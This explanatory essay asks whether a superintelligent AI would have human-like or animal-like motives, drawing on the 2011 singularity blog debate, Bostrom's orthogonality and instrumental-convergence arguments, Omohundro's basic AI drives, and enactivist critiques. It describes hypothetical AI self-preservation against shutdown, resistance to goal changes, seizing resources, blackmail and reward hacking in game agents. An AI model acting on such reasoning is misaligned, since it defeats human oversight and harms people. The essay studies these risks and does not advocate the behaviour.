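# Whether superintelligent AI would inherit human-like or animal-like motivations

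## The question and the terms it turns on

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what such a system would want. People fear death, compete for rank, love their children and feel guilt because natural selection produced brains with these motives. No AI has that history, but engineers could copy a brain, imitate parts of one, or train a system on text that people wrote, and each method might give the system some human motives. The answer matters for safety because people often picture dangerous AI as a machine that resents its makers or wants to rule them, and a common reply is that a machine would have no reason to do either.

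### The 2011 exchange

In June 2011, bloggers arguing about the singularity raised the issues that still divide people on this subject. *The AI Singularity is Dead; Long Live the Cybernetic Singularity* (Munkittrick, 2011) described the singularity as an explosion of intelligence that begins when AI reaches human level and starts to improve itself. Charles Stross, a British science fiction writer, had often used the idea in novels. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, a blog post reproduced on the programmers' site CodeProject, he conceded that he could not prove a singularity impossible, but he thought it unlikely for a reason that had to do with motives.

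Stross reasoned that superintelligence would arrive in increments, by way of human-equivalent AI. But he argued that human intelligence grew out of human physiology and survived natural selection only because it helped its owners survive. Traits that made a primate fitter are of little use to a machine, or to people who have spent years building one to do work. Those people want software that understands language and takes hints, so they will leave out the need for sleep, the laziness, the emotional instability and the "motivations of its own". Stross did not want a self-driving car that argued about the destination, or a robot housekeeper that watched sport on television all day. He predicted increasingly solicitous machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", and saw a risk of disaster only if people harboured self-destructive impulses.

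Stross also described a design he took from the novelist Karl Schroeder. On this view, consciousness is a way of modelling what goes on inside a body, normally one's own. Some people with neurological damage attach their sense of identity to an outside object instead. Engineers might therefore build an AI whose sense of self centres on the person it serves. The AI could still endanger that person by accident, but Stross thought it no more likely to attack them deliberately than people are to shoot themselves in the head.

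Stross's argument has a gap between motives and ability. If "human-equivalent" means equal to a person in ability, then leaving out laziness and self-interest does not make the AI less capable, and superintelligence remains possible. His conclusion follows only if human ability requires human motives, and he gave no argument for that. In the comments that CodeProject preserves, one reader came close to this objection, remarking that Stross had considered self-improving AI on a human template and not self-improving AI in general. Another reader doubted the premise about builders and claimed to know half a dozen people, the reader included, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could.

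Michael Anissimov, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, pressed both points. He began by overstating Stross's view, taking him to believe that human-level AI was impossible, as Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2* (2011) shows. He also wrote, "Just because you don't want it doesn't mean that we won't build it," in a passage that The New Atlantis quoted with alarm. His more substantial reply, which he shared with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, was that general intelligence need not work the way human intelligence does or arise the way it did. In an exchange that Futurismic's *Singularity linkage* records, Anissimov argued that humans reason with rough rules that were good enough to keep their ancestors alive until they reproduced. He argued that engineers could instead build a mind that was "naturally Bayesian", meaning it would weigh evidence by the laws of probability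 without effort.

Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, Dambrot (2011) asked him that same month how closely his design followed the human brain. Goertzel said it was not based on neuroscience, because nobody knew enough neuroscience to guide the design of an AI. He drew on cognitive psychology, such as its distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing facts. He described the work as "engineering, not evolution". Years earlier he had considered letting a mind evolve in an artificial ecosystem spread across the internet, but he dropped the idea because simulating an ecosystem would take orders of magnitude more computing power than simulating one brain.

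Alex Knapp, a writer at Forbes, sided with Stross. He called Anissimov's reply "magical thinking", a phrase he soon apologised for, and objected that nobody can simply work around the problem when so much of human thought remains unknown. In a later comment that appears in Futurismic, he argued more precisely that nobody knows how intelligence works in the human brain, so the chance of designing an artificial one is small.

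Knapp and Goertzel both accepted that neuroscience is immature but drew opposite conclusions, because they disagreed about whether an engineer must understand natural intelligence before building the artificial kind. Futurismic's blogger compared this disagreement to a dispute then under way between the linguist Noam Chomsky, who rejected attempts to recreate a system without understanding it, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, who held that statistical analysis of enough data could give the same results without that understanding. Knapp's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with his own observation that apes, octopuses, dolphins and parrots can all solve problems by reasoning, with intelligence that differs from the human sort in kind and not only in degree. If he is right, there is more than one kind of natural intelligence, and the human mechanism is not the only one worth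 understanding. Anissimov instead compared AI to flying machines, pointing out that nobody had to copy a bird to build one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* later developed that comparison at length.

The economist Robin Hanson, who also doubted the singularity, objected to the term "intelligence". He wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a "comprehensive theory of intelligence" is pretty much a comprehensive theory of "betterness", and that theories of betterness are unlikely to add great power. If "intelligence" is only a label for being good at many unrelated things, there is no single quantity for a machine to increase. A commenter replied that a common mechanism might well lie behind many kinds of problem-solving, even though none makes both a cup of tea and a car better. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), a philosophical paper on the motives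 of advanced AI, avoids part of the difficulty by defining intelligence more narrowly, as roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. This definition separates ability from motive by stipulation, so it cannot by itself show that a real system with that skill would lack human-like or animal-like motives.

Hanson also answered Stross directly, in *Stross on Singularity* on Overcoming Bias. He suspected that most thoughtful believers in the singularity would agree that programmers would make an AI solicitous and spare it human failings where they could. But he thought this gave no indication of when AI would arrive, how fast it would improve or how concentrated its growth would be. In his view, Stross had shown at most that AI would be unlike people.

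### Three claims

The participants often talked past one another because they were debating three claims, and a person can accept any one of them without accepting the others.

- Claim A: the road to superintelligence requires human-like or animal-like goals.
- Claim B: the road to superintelligence requires reverse-engineering the brain, that is, working out how the brain produces intelligence in enough detail to rebuild it.
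- Claim C: if A and B are both false, unfriendly AI is no worry. "Unfriendly AI" here means a powerful AI whose goals lead it to harm humanity, whether or not it bears any ill will.

Either of claims A and B could be true without the other. Goertzel's abandoned ecosystem might have produced creatures with hunger, fear and rivalry without anyone having decoded a brain. A team that had decoded the brain might rebuild the parts that learn and plan and leave out the parts that produce fear. Borrowing from biology also doesn't always count as reverse-engineering. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts how Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts laid a foundation for artificial intelligence in 1943 by treating each brain cell as a simple switch, either on or off. They drastically simplified the brain without knowing how it thinks.

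Stross's forecast that human-equivalent AI is unlikely looks weaker after fifteen years of progress in AI. But his picture of the serving hand does not depend on that forecast, and claim C fits naturally with the picture. A machine without ambition, resentment or fear of death seems to have no motive for hurting anybody.

That reasoning has two gaps. First, denying claim A means only that a superintelligence *could* lack human-like and animal-like goals. The systems people actually build may still have them, because builders may use a method that produces such goals by accident, or may want them. Second, an AI without human motivations still has other goals. Bostrom's examples include an AI whose only fundamental aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Suppose engineers build it without studying the brain or giving it any animal drives. Claims A and B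 are then false, but the AI still has uses for energy, machinery and access to beaches, and its goal gives no weight to the people who need the same things. Nobody expects this particular machine, but the example is consistent, and it shows that C does not follow from denying A and B, since the danger remains when both are false.

C requires a further premise, that only human-like or animal-like motives could make a powerful AI dangerous and that the AIs people build will be free of them. Anissimov rejected this premise. He held that AI needed neither human motives nor a copied brain, and that a singularity that went wrong could wipe out all of humanity. Futurismic's blogger acknowledged the risk but doubted it was likely, ranking it with a rogue asteroid or somewhat below. That doubt is a reason for calm, but it concerns the odds of superintelligence rather than what a superintelligence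 would want.

The premise has some merit, because ordinary tools do harm only through accident or through their users, and Stross's AI with its self in another person would be a tool of that kind. But this defence holds only if every builder wants such a design and the design works. A reader of Overcoming Bias asked how the makers of a godlike AI would guarantee that its agenda fitted the well-being of everyone else.

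Rejecting claims A and B can even make the outlook worse. If claim B is false, superintelligence doesn't have to wait for neuroscience and could arrive sooner. If claim A is false, an AI may lack human restraints as well as human appetites. Athena Andreadis, a molecular biologist whose essay Futurismic excerpted during the dispute, feared that a mind recreated in a computer, without a body or a setting, might lose its capacity for empathy. Without empathy, she wrote, "we are at best idiot savants, at worst psychotic killers". She supported this with a short story rather than data, and she was writing about human minds moved into machines. Her concern still gives a reason to question the assumption that an AI would lack only the bad parts of human motivation.

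### Goals, drives and motives

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with another goal. For a man who works nights to pay for his daughter's schooling, the wage is an instrumental goal and her welfare is most likely a final one. The same aim can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. People commonly value their own survival for its own sake. An AI might not, but it could still have reason to keep operating because that would help it pursue its goal. A person and such an AI may behave alike until circumstances change. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself exactly. An AI that cared only about its task could therefore accept deletion once a copy had taken the task over, while a person who fears death would find little comfort in the same arrangement.

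A drive, such as hunger, fear or curiosity, is a built-in push towards some kind of state or action. The word has caused confusion in writing about AI. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used "basic drives" for tendencies that an advanced AI will show unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He meant mostly what Bostrom calls instrumental goals. Bostrom disliked the term because it suggests an urge that people feel and can sometimes resist through willpower. He remarked that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so helps most of them get what they want.

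Animal-like motives are those that humans share with other mammals, such as self-preservation, dominance, attachment and care of young. Human-like motives cover the broader range found in people, including social and moral ones such as pride, loyalty and guilt. Bostrom discusses similar motives in hypothetical aliens. He would not be surprised if an intelligent alien, as a product of evolution, cared about food, injury, predators and offspring, and if one from a social species also showed loyalty to its group, resentment of free-riders and some concern for its reputation. He argued that an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. An AI may acquire the two groups of motives in different ways, if it acquires them at all, so evidence that it has something like guilt is not evidence that it has something like a mammal's urge to dominate.

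### How to predict what an AI will want

Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He also gives three grounds on which we could still predict a superintelligent AI's motivations.

Design is the most straightforward ground for predicting what an AI will pursue. If its makers can give it a stable goal of their choosing, then anyone who knows the goal knows what the AI will pursue, and greater intelligence will only make it more resourceful. If the makers of Stross's robot housekeeper succeed in making it care only about the needs of the household, it will attend to those needs and ignore the television. Stross's confidence rests entirely on design, so it depends on the makers succeeding. Bostrom warns that a combination of intelligence and goal may be logically possible but not easy to build.

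An AI may also get its motives from a human source. Bostrom's example is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. An emulation of a devoted mother might still love her children, perhaps even after engineers had made it far more capable than she was. Bostrom advises caution because copying or later enhancement could corrupt the original values. Goertzel gave Dambrot a reason for such caution. He said that a well-known simulation of a small column of brain tissue matched the real column's inputs and outputs only statistically, and he compared it to an imitation of his speech that had the right acoustics but none of the information. If the mother's emulation were no more accurate than that, there would be no reason to expect her love to survive.

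The remaining ground for prediction is instrumental convergence, the claim that some means are useful for so many ends that an intelligent agent is likely to seek them whatever its final goal. It applies even if the AI had no competent designer and was not copied from a human mind. An AI whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot calculate while it is off. These predictions become more reliable as the agent becomes more intelligent, since it is then more likely to recognise what would serve its goal.

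In 2011 the bloggers mostly pictured programmers writing an AI by hand or scientists copying a brain. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and many AI agents, are built differently, in two phases. In pretraining, developers use vast amounts of mostly human-written text to train a neural network, a web of adjustable numerical connections. An algorithm alters the connections so that the network gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. To predict well, the network must capture how people talk and act, including when they are frightened, jealous or ashamed, and this lets it simulate many characters, or personas. Pretraining is thus a second way, besides brain copying, that an AI could inherit human-like motivations. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. They train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement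 learning, in which an algorithm strengthens behaviour that scores highly with human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether software runs. Post-training is the main stage at which developers deliberately try to set an AI's goals, but they can reward only the behaviour that their scoring detects, which is not always the behaviour they intended.

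## Whether intelligence by itself brings motives

Some philosophers hold that any sufficiently intelligent mind would see what is right and act on it. Some cognitive scientists hold that any mind with many needs and little time must have something like emotions. If either group is correct, a superintelligence would share at least some motives with people, however developers built and trained it.

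### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argues that intelligence does not bring any particular motive with it. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" could, in principle, go with "more or less any final goal". Nobody could therefore work out an agent's final goal from its intelligence alone.

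The phrase "more or less" covers a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent has a goal only if the goal guides its decisions, and guiding decisions takes some processing power. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

Because the thesis concerns possible agents, it does not predict what any real AI will want. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cautiously concludes from it that even if developers train a system to reason superbly about how to achieve its ends, this skill does not guarantee that the system will value human welfare or be averse to power.

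Bostrom finds support for the orthogonality thesis in the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone to act. Someone who believes it is about to rain takes an umbrella only if they would rather stay dry. If Hume was right, greater intelligence gives an agent more accurate beliefs and better plans but no new desires. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, presents it as similar to Hume's view but narrower, and suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence" for the ability it discusses.

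The thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, can move an agent without any prior desire. Bostrom suggests that the agent might have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. Engineers might also build a system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs or desires but still steers events towards a goal. He presents these as possibilities and does not prove any of them, so an opponent can fairly answer that describing an agent does not show that it could exist.

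### The space of possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, argues that two AIs could differ from each other far more than any two people do. People belong to one sexually reproducing species and share a brain design, while "AI" covers any other design that might work. He reasons that a trillion bits can take 2 to the power of a trillion forms, each of which might specify a mind, so a claim that all these minds share some motive has that many chances to be false.

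However many kinds of mind are possible, they could all still have something in common. For example, physics prevents any of them from sending a signal faster than light. A claim that all intelligent minds share a motive needs a similarly general reason, and familiarity with human beings cannot supply one. The number of possible minds also does not show which ones people will build, because developers do not pick designs at random.

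Differences between people can make the range of human minds look wider than it is. Bostrom's example is the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem very different but whose brains would look nearly identical side by side. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applies the same idea to motives. MIRI describes human minds as a "tiny dot" among possible designs, and so sees no reason to expect a superintelligence to share the complex motives of humans and other mammals unless it is a whole brain emulation. That exception now looks too narrow because it leaves out AI trained on human text.

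Yudkowsky illustrates the opposite assumption with the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he suggests that the artist never asked whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. The artist treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, though it depended on the human male looking at her. This is anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that may not have them.

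*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why people make this mistake so easily. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works well when the two minds are alike. Readers who would have laughed at a monster lusting after a pine tree saw nothing odd in the covers. Yudkowsky and Soares find the same error in the idea that AIs will resent their unpaid work and take revenge. They reject that argument even though they believe superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity.

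They also warn against the reverse error, which they call mechanomorphism, of assuming that a mind unlike a human one must behave like a stereotypical machine. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, because chess at his level took intuition and imagination. Seven years later IBM's computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him, and he called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had found the move by searching through an enormous number of positions. It had no passion for chess and no wish to prove itself the best, and in 1997 it beat him in a match. Deep Blue shows that a machine can match what people achieve through ambition and flair without having either, though chess is too narrow a skill to show that general intelligence could do without human motives.

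### Whether a superintelligence would discover morality

The usual illustration of the orthogonality thesis is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. It may seem that anything so intelligent would see that this goal is foolish, and Müller and Cannon (2021) make this intuition precise in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They argue that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that machines will escape human control relies on general intelligence, the kind humans have but greater, while the orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one already has. A person brought up to care only about paperclips could reflect on that goal and give it up. A machine with more general intelligence than any person should be able to do the same,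 so they conclude that the thesis cannot support the argument for danger.

Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent AI that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that it would realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that killing people is bad and that promises matter.

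Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider those claims and would reject them. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "better" means "more games won", and keeping a promise for its own sake wins no games. The same reasoning applies to the goal itself. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to care about ecosystems instead can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, so it should nearly always keep the goal it has.

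An agent can sometimes have reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it complies. The maximiser would then give up its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goal is partly about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what his opponents dispute.

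In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung separates moral understanding from moral motivation. Dung points out that the orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to give better answers than anyone ever has about what people ought to do, and even to write the best papers on ethics, without caring about morality. People do sometimes revise their deepest aims, but Dung suggests that a superintelligence's aims may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which nobody argues themselves out of.

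The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more modest claim, that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, AIs might usually acquire moral abilities as they became more capable, though an amoral superintelligence would still be possible. In a summary of the paper, Dung adds an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported Nazi Germany. But both pieces of evidence come from humans, most of whom already have some concern for others that their intelligence can build on, so neither can show that intelligence would create such concern where there was none.

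A more ambitious argument draws on metaethics, the study of what morality is. It needs all of the following to be true:

- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- A sufficiently intelligent agent can find them out.
- Anyone who judges that an act is morally required has some motivation to do it (moral internalism).

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and concedes that, if true, it would defeat most of his argument. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. But fewer may hold both views than these figures suggest, because Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

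Even the full combination may give less protection than it seems to. Dung considers a professor of moral philosophy who explains perfectly why lying is wrong and lies without hesitation. Internalists accept that such a person could exist but deny that the professor sincerely judges lying to be wrong. They could likewise say that a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone never made a genuine moral judgement, but this would not prevent the killing. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

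Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be brilliant at predicting and planning. Likewise, a powerful AI might lack whatever faculty makes a fully rational agent respond to moral facts.

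Dung's reply is convincing against the claim that a superintelligence *must* be moral, but it does not show how likely one is to be moral. Häggström reports a suggestion by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong that lies between the two extremes. A mind that kept revising its goals might settle on one of a limited number of stopping points, and its starting goals would help determine which one. If moral insight did guide a superintelligence, it would bring moral concern but need not bring fear, rivalry or a wish to live. The result need not favour humanity either. In an example Häggström takes from Bostrom, pleasure is the only thing that matters morally, so a perfectly moral superintelligence might convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

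### Emotion as a way of setting priorities

Even a mind with no interest in morality has to decide what to do next. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that computer programs could not think as people do, partly because human thinking is closely linked to emotion and serves many motives at once. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Herbert Simon (1967) tried to show how an information-processing system could have both features. Simon helped found AI research, but this paper was about people.

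Simon began from the fact that the brain can attend to only a few things at a time. That alone does not create a need for emotion, because goals can wait in a queue or each have a fixed time, as sleep does. One activity can also satisfy several requirements. Simon's example is a gentleman who wants to relieve his hunger while wearing a dinner jacket and eating roast beef that he has come by legally. Simple rules can end each task. Simon called two of them "impatience" and "discouragement", but they only stop a program after a certain time or after a certain set of methods has failed.

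A queue fails when something urgent happens. A person who finishes a train of thought before reacting to a falling rock may not survive, so Simon argued that an organism needs an interrupt system. Part of this system monitors for urgent events more or less continuously, and when one occurs, the system can interrupt whatever the organism is doing. A loud noise, severe hunger or a worrying memory can all trigger it. Simon identified this mechanism with emotion, though he largely left out the bodily arousal and feelings that go with it. His account also explains why practice makes people calmer. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but learns with practice to do both.

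Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher applied this kind of reasoning to machines in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), which describes emotions as products of the interaction between motives, beliefs and perceptions. For example, something that fulfils or violates one motive can disturb the processes that other motives have started. In a 1990 post on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, Sloman agreed with another researcher that emotions may emerge from the behaviour a system needs to survive in the real world. On this account, a robot with enough motives and a demanding environment would develop emotions without engineers having to install them.

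Simon's argument is strongest as a claim about structure, since an AI that acts in a changing world probably does need priorities and a way to interrupt itself. Running many processes at once would not remove this need because, as Simon observed, parallel processes that depend on one another need something to coordinate them, and the coordinator has to work serially. But ordinary computers already have interrupts, and few people would say that a laptop feels fear when its battery runs low. Fear and jealousy are recognisably human because of the events that trigger them and the responses that follow, and Simon's argument does not require a machine to share those. A language model may acquire representations of human emotions from text, but it would do so through imitation, not because intelligence requires them.

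### Damaged emotions and the problem of relevance

People with damaged emotional systems seem to provide more direct evidence that good judgement needs emotion. In the 1990s the neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. They scored normally on intelligence tests but made ruinous decisions about money, work and other people. Damasio proposed that bodily feelings normally mark some options as good and others as bad before deliberate reasoning begins, leaving fewer to compare. Edge's *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* mentions such patients to show how much people depend on values that evolution gave them. It concludes that an AI, which did not evolve, would have only the values its makers chose.

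Damasio's patients show what happens when a brain that relies on emotion loses part of it, but not that every mind must rely on emotion. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* makes the same point with the example of an ambitious young chess player, whose game would collapse if they suddenly lost all desire to win. Deep Blue never relied on that desire. The comparison is limited because chess has fixed rules and a clear objective, while the patients struggled in ordinary life, where a person has to judge which of countless considerations matter.

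Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no agent could work out every consequence of every action and then pick the outcome it values most. Even a game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns allows roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world has no fixed list of moves. An agent therefore has to ignore almost everything, and Heylighen thinks its values determine what it notices. Pain and bad smells, for instance, direct an animal's attention to things that could harm it. Language models learn what is relevant from human writing, and in his view they absorb human values in the process. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them.

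Heylighen is probably right that a capable mind cannot consist of pure reasoning with a goal attached at the end, because it needs some sense, at each step, of what is worth considering. But that sense has to suit the agent's own goal, which need not be a human one. A paperclip maximiser would benefit from noticing the price of steel but could ignore the beauty of a sunset. It would also need to know what people value to predict them, but it could know this without sharing those values. Heylighen's point about language models concerns one way of building an AI, so it does not affect Bostrom's claim about which agents are possible.

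According to Dung, proof that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities would undermine that claim. Current methods give some reason to doubt such a need, because engineers can use reinforcement learning to make a system excel at earning almost any reward that does not come too rarely. Some video game systems, for example, have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If not, some drives might come with the ability to learn, and curiosity is the candidate that researchers dispute most.

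### Living things and what matters to them

A different objection to AI motives comes from researchers in the enactive approach to cognitive science, who hold that only something like a living body can really want anything. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traces the idea to the Chilean scientists Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana, who coined the word "autopoiesis", or self-creation. A living cell is a network of chemical processes that constantly makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

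The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added in 2005 that a cell must let in matter and energy to keep rebuilding itself, but must also stay separate from its surroundings, or it will dissolve. It therefore has to regulate what passes through its membrane according to its own state and outside conditions, and it dies if it fails. That is why things can be good or bad for the cell, as they can't be for a stone. Heylighen gives the example of a bacterium that changes direction when food becomes scarcer along its path. Enactivists hold that human concerns are elaborate descendants of this basic concern with staying alive.

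A language model has no such stake in what it does, because its output does not maintain it and a wrong answer does not make it break down. Heylighen notes that an AI would stop if its data centre lost power, because staff and equipment keep it running and it plays no part in that work. Enactivists conclude that nothing matters to present AI, so it wants nothing. This contradicts the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who told Quanta that a sufficiently intelligent agent would adopt survival as a subgoal because it must survive to carry out its task. Enactivists hold that only a being that already cares about existing can care about a task.

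Di Paolo thinks a machine could have real concerns. He imagines a robot that loses its skills unless it practises them but can overheat when it does. Such a robot would have something close to an animal's concern for itself. It would make a poor servant, and might ask to leave a task until the next day.

A model's output can affect the model, because reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to how its output scores. An enactivist can fairly answer that engineers and their software make these adjustments, and that the model would not decay if they stopped.

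If the enactive account of concern is right, it counts against claim A, that reaching superintelligence requires human-like or animal-like goals. Heylighen describes today's language models as remarkably intelligent but denies that they have any drive to preserve themselves. If both are true, a system can be very intelligent without having the most basic animal motive. An enactivist could avoid this conclusion by denying that language models are really intelligent, but the models would still solve the same problems.

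The argument about survival may show that an AI could not value its own existence for its own sake. That would not refute Hinton's claim, which is about survival as a means to other goals. An AI could plan to avoid being switched off without fearing it, just as it could look for a way around a locked door without fearing the door.

Much of the disagreement is about what "want" means. Enactivists say that wanting something means having a stake in it. Dung uses a less demanding definition, under which a system has a goal if its behaviour follows a certain pattern. Deep Blue wanted to win only in Dung's sense, but it still beat Kasparov. MIRI makes a related point about consciousness by quoting the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that asking whether a machine can really think was no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim.

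An AI can do harm by pursuing a goal, even without human-like or animal-like drives, and the critics' own examples support this. Heylighen imagines an AI that tries to save its user's job by finding incriminating information about the user's boss and using it for blackmail. He thinks safeguards can prevent such an obvious wrong, but the AI needs no ambition or survival instinct to attempt it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told Quanta that belief in an AI instinct for self-preservation is an illusion, also warned that systems with access to a person's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if they were only playing a role.

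## Survival and power as means to other goals

Instrumental convergence implies that a machine may have a reason to stay switched on even if it doesn't value its own survival. The strength of that reason depends on the machine's goals and what other options it has.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Stephen Omohundro presented the argument at a conference on general AI in Memphis in March 2008, using a chess-playing robot as his example. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, predicted that unless its makers designed it very carefully, the robot would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", stopping people from unplugging it, breaking into other machines to copy itself, and stealing resources.

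He began by defining an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. A powerful system can take actions that change itself. Better software would help the robot in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a careless change that altered its goal would do equally lasting damage, so it also has a reason to study itself and work out exactly what its goal is before it changes anything.

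Omohundro then argued that such systems would become more and more rational. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off by their own standards. Competitors profit from such inconsistencies, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them, but only once a competitor has found them. A system that can rewrite itself could remove the rest before any competitor finds them. It would eventually act as if it gave every possible outcome a score, called a utility, and chose the action with the highest expected score.

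The chess robot's utility depends only on chess, and the other predictions follow from that. If somebody turns it off, it plays no more games. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains that the robot resists having its utility function changed to also value checkers, because it will then play less chess. More matter, energy and time would allow it to play more or better chess, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts in getting them.

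In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected almost all systems to also protect the way they measure success. Whether they do depends on how the designers word the goal. A robot whose goal is to maximize the number in its win counter can increase the number directly, while a robot whose goal is to win games gains nothing by doing so.

Omohundro later reduced the survival argument to one sentence about a robot that wants to play good chess and cannot play while it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reported that his nine-year-old nephew could easily explain it to friends, although adults at his lectures had stood up, red-faced, to object.

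### When each means fails

Bostrom lists five convergent means: self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He claims only that each would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and he describes exceptions to all of them.

Survival helps an agent only if its goal extends into the future and the agent can still affect the outcome then. Bostrom thinks preserving the goal matters more to software that can copy itself than preserving any particular body or program.

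An agent also sometimes gains by changing its goals. Other agents may refuse to deal with it because they do not trust it to keep its promises. If it can make itself value keeping promises for its own sake, and let them inspect the change, it gets the deal. It can make a threat to retaliate believable in the same way, by making itself value retaliation whatever the consequences. An agent might also delete part of a complicated goal if that part takes up storage and will probably never affect a decision. A system with very few resources might even accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting somebody's products.

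Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent that drops its goal is not necessarily making a mistake, though an agent that judges the future by its present goal would still usually prefer to keep that goal.

Becoming more intelligent takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He also doubts that agents have a general reason to remove every inconsistency in their beliefs. A bookmaker could exploit those inconsistencies, but an agent that never bets loses little by leaving them alone. This weakens Omohundro's argument that competition pushes agents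 toward near-perfect rationality. An agent has the strongest reason to improve its thinking if it has an open-ended goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, since it could then control the whole future. Better technology also takes time and effort, including the work of developing it and learning to use it.

Extra resources are not worth acquiring if the agent lacks the technology to use them or if rivals of similar strength have already claimed them. But even an agent with a modest goal may seek more resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. It would stop only if checking had some drawback or if it had something better to do.

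### The arithmetic of keeping options open

A small example shows why survival might help with most goals. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or continue and choose any one of three others. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so we model the values it places on the four outcomes as independent draws from the same continuous distribution, which makes the chance of a tie zero.

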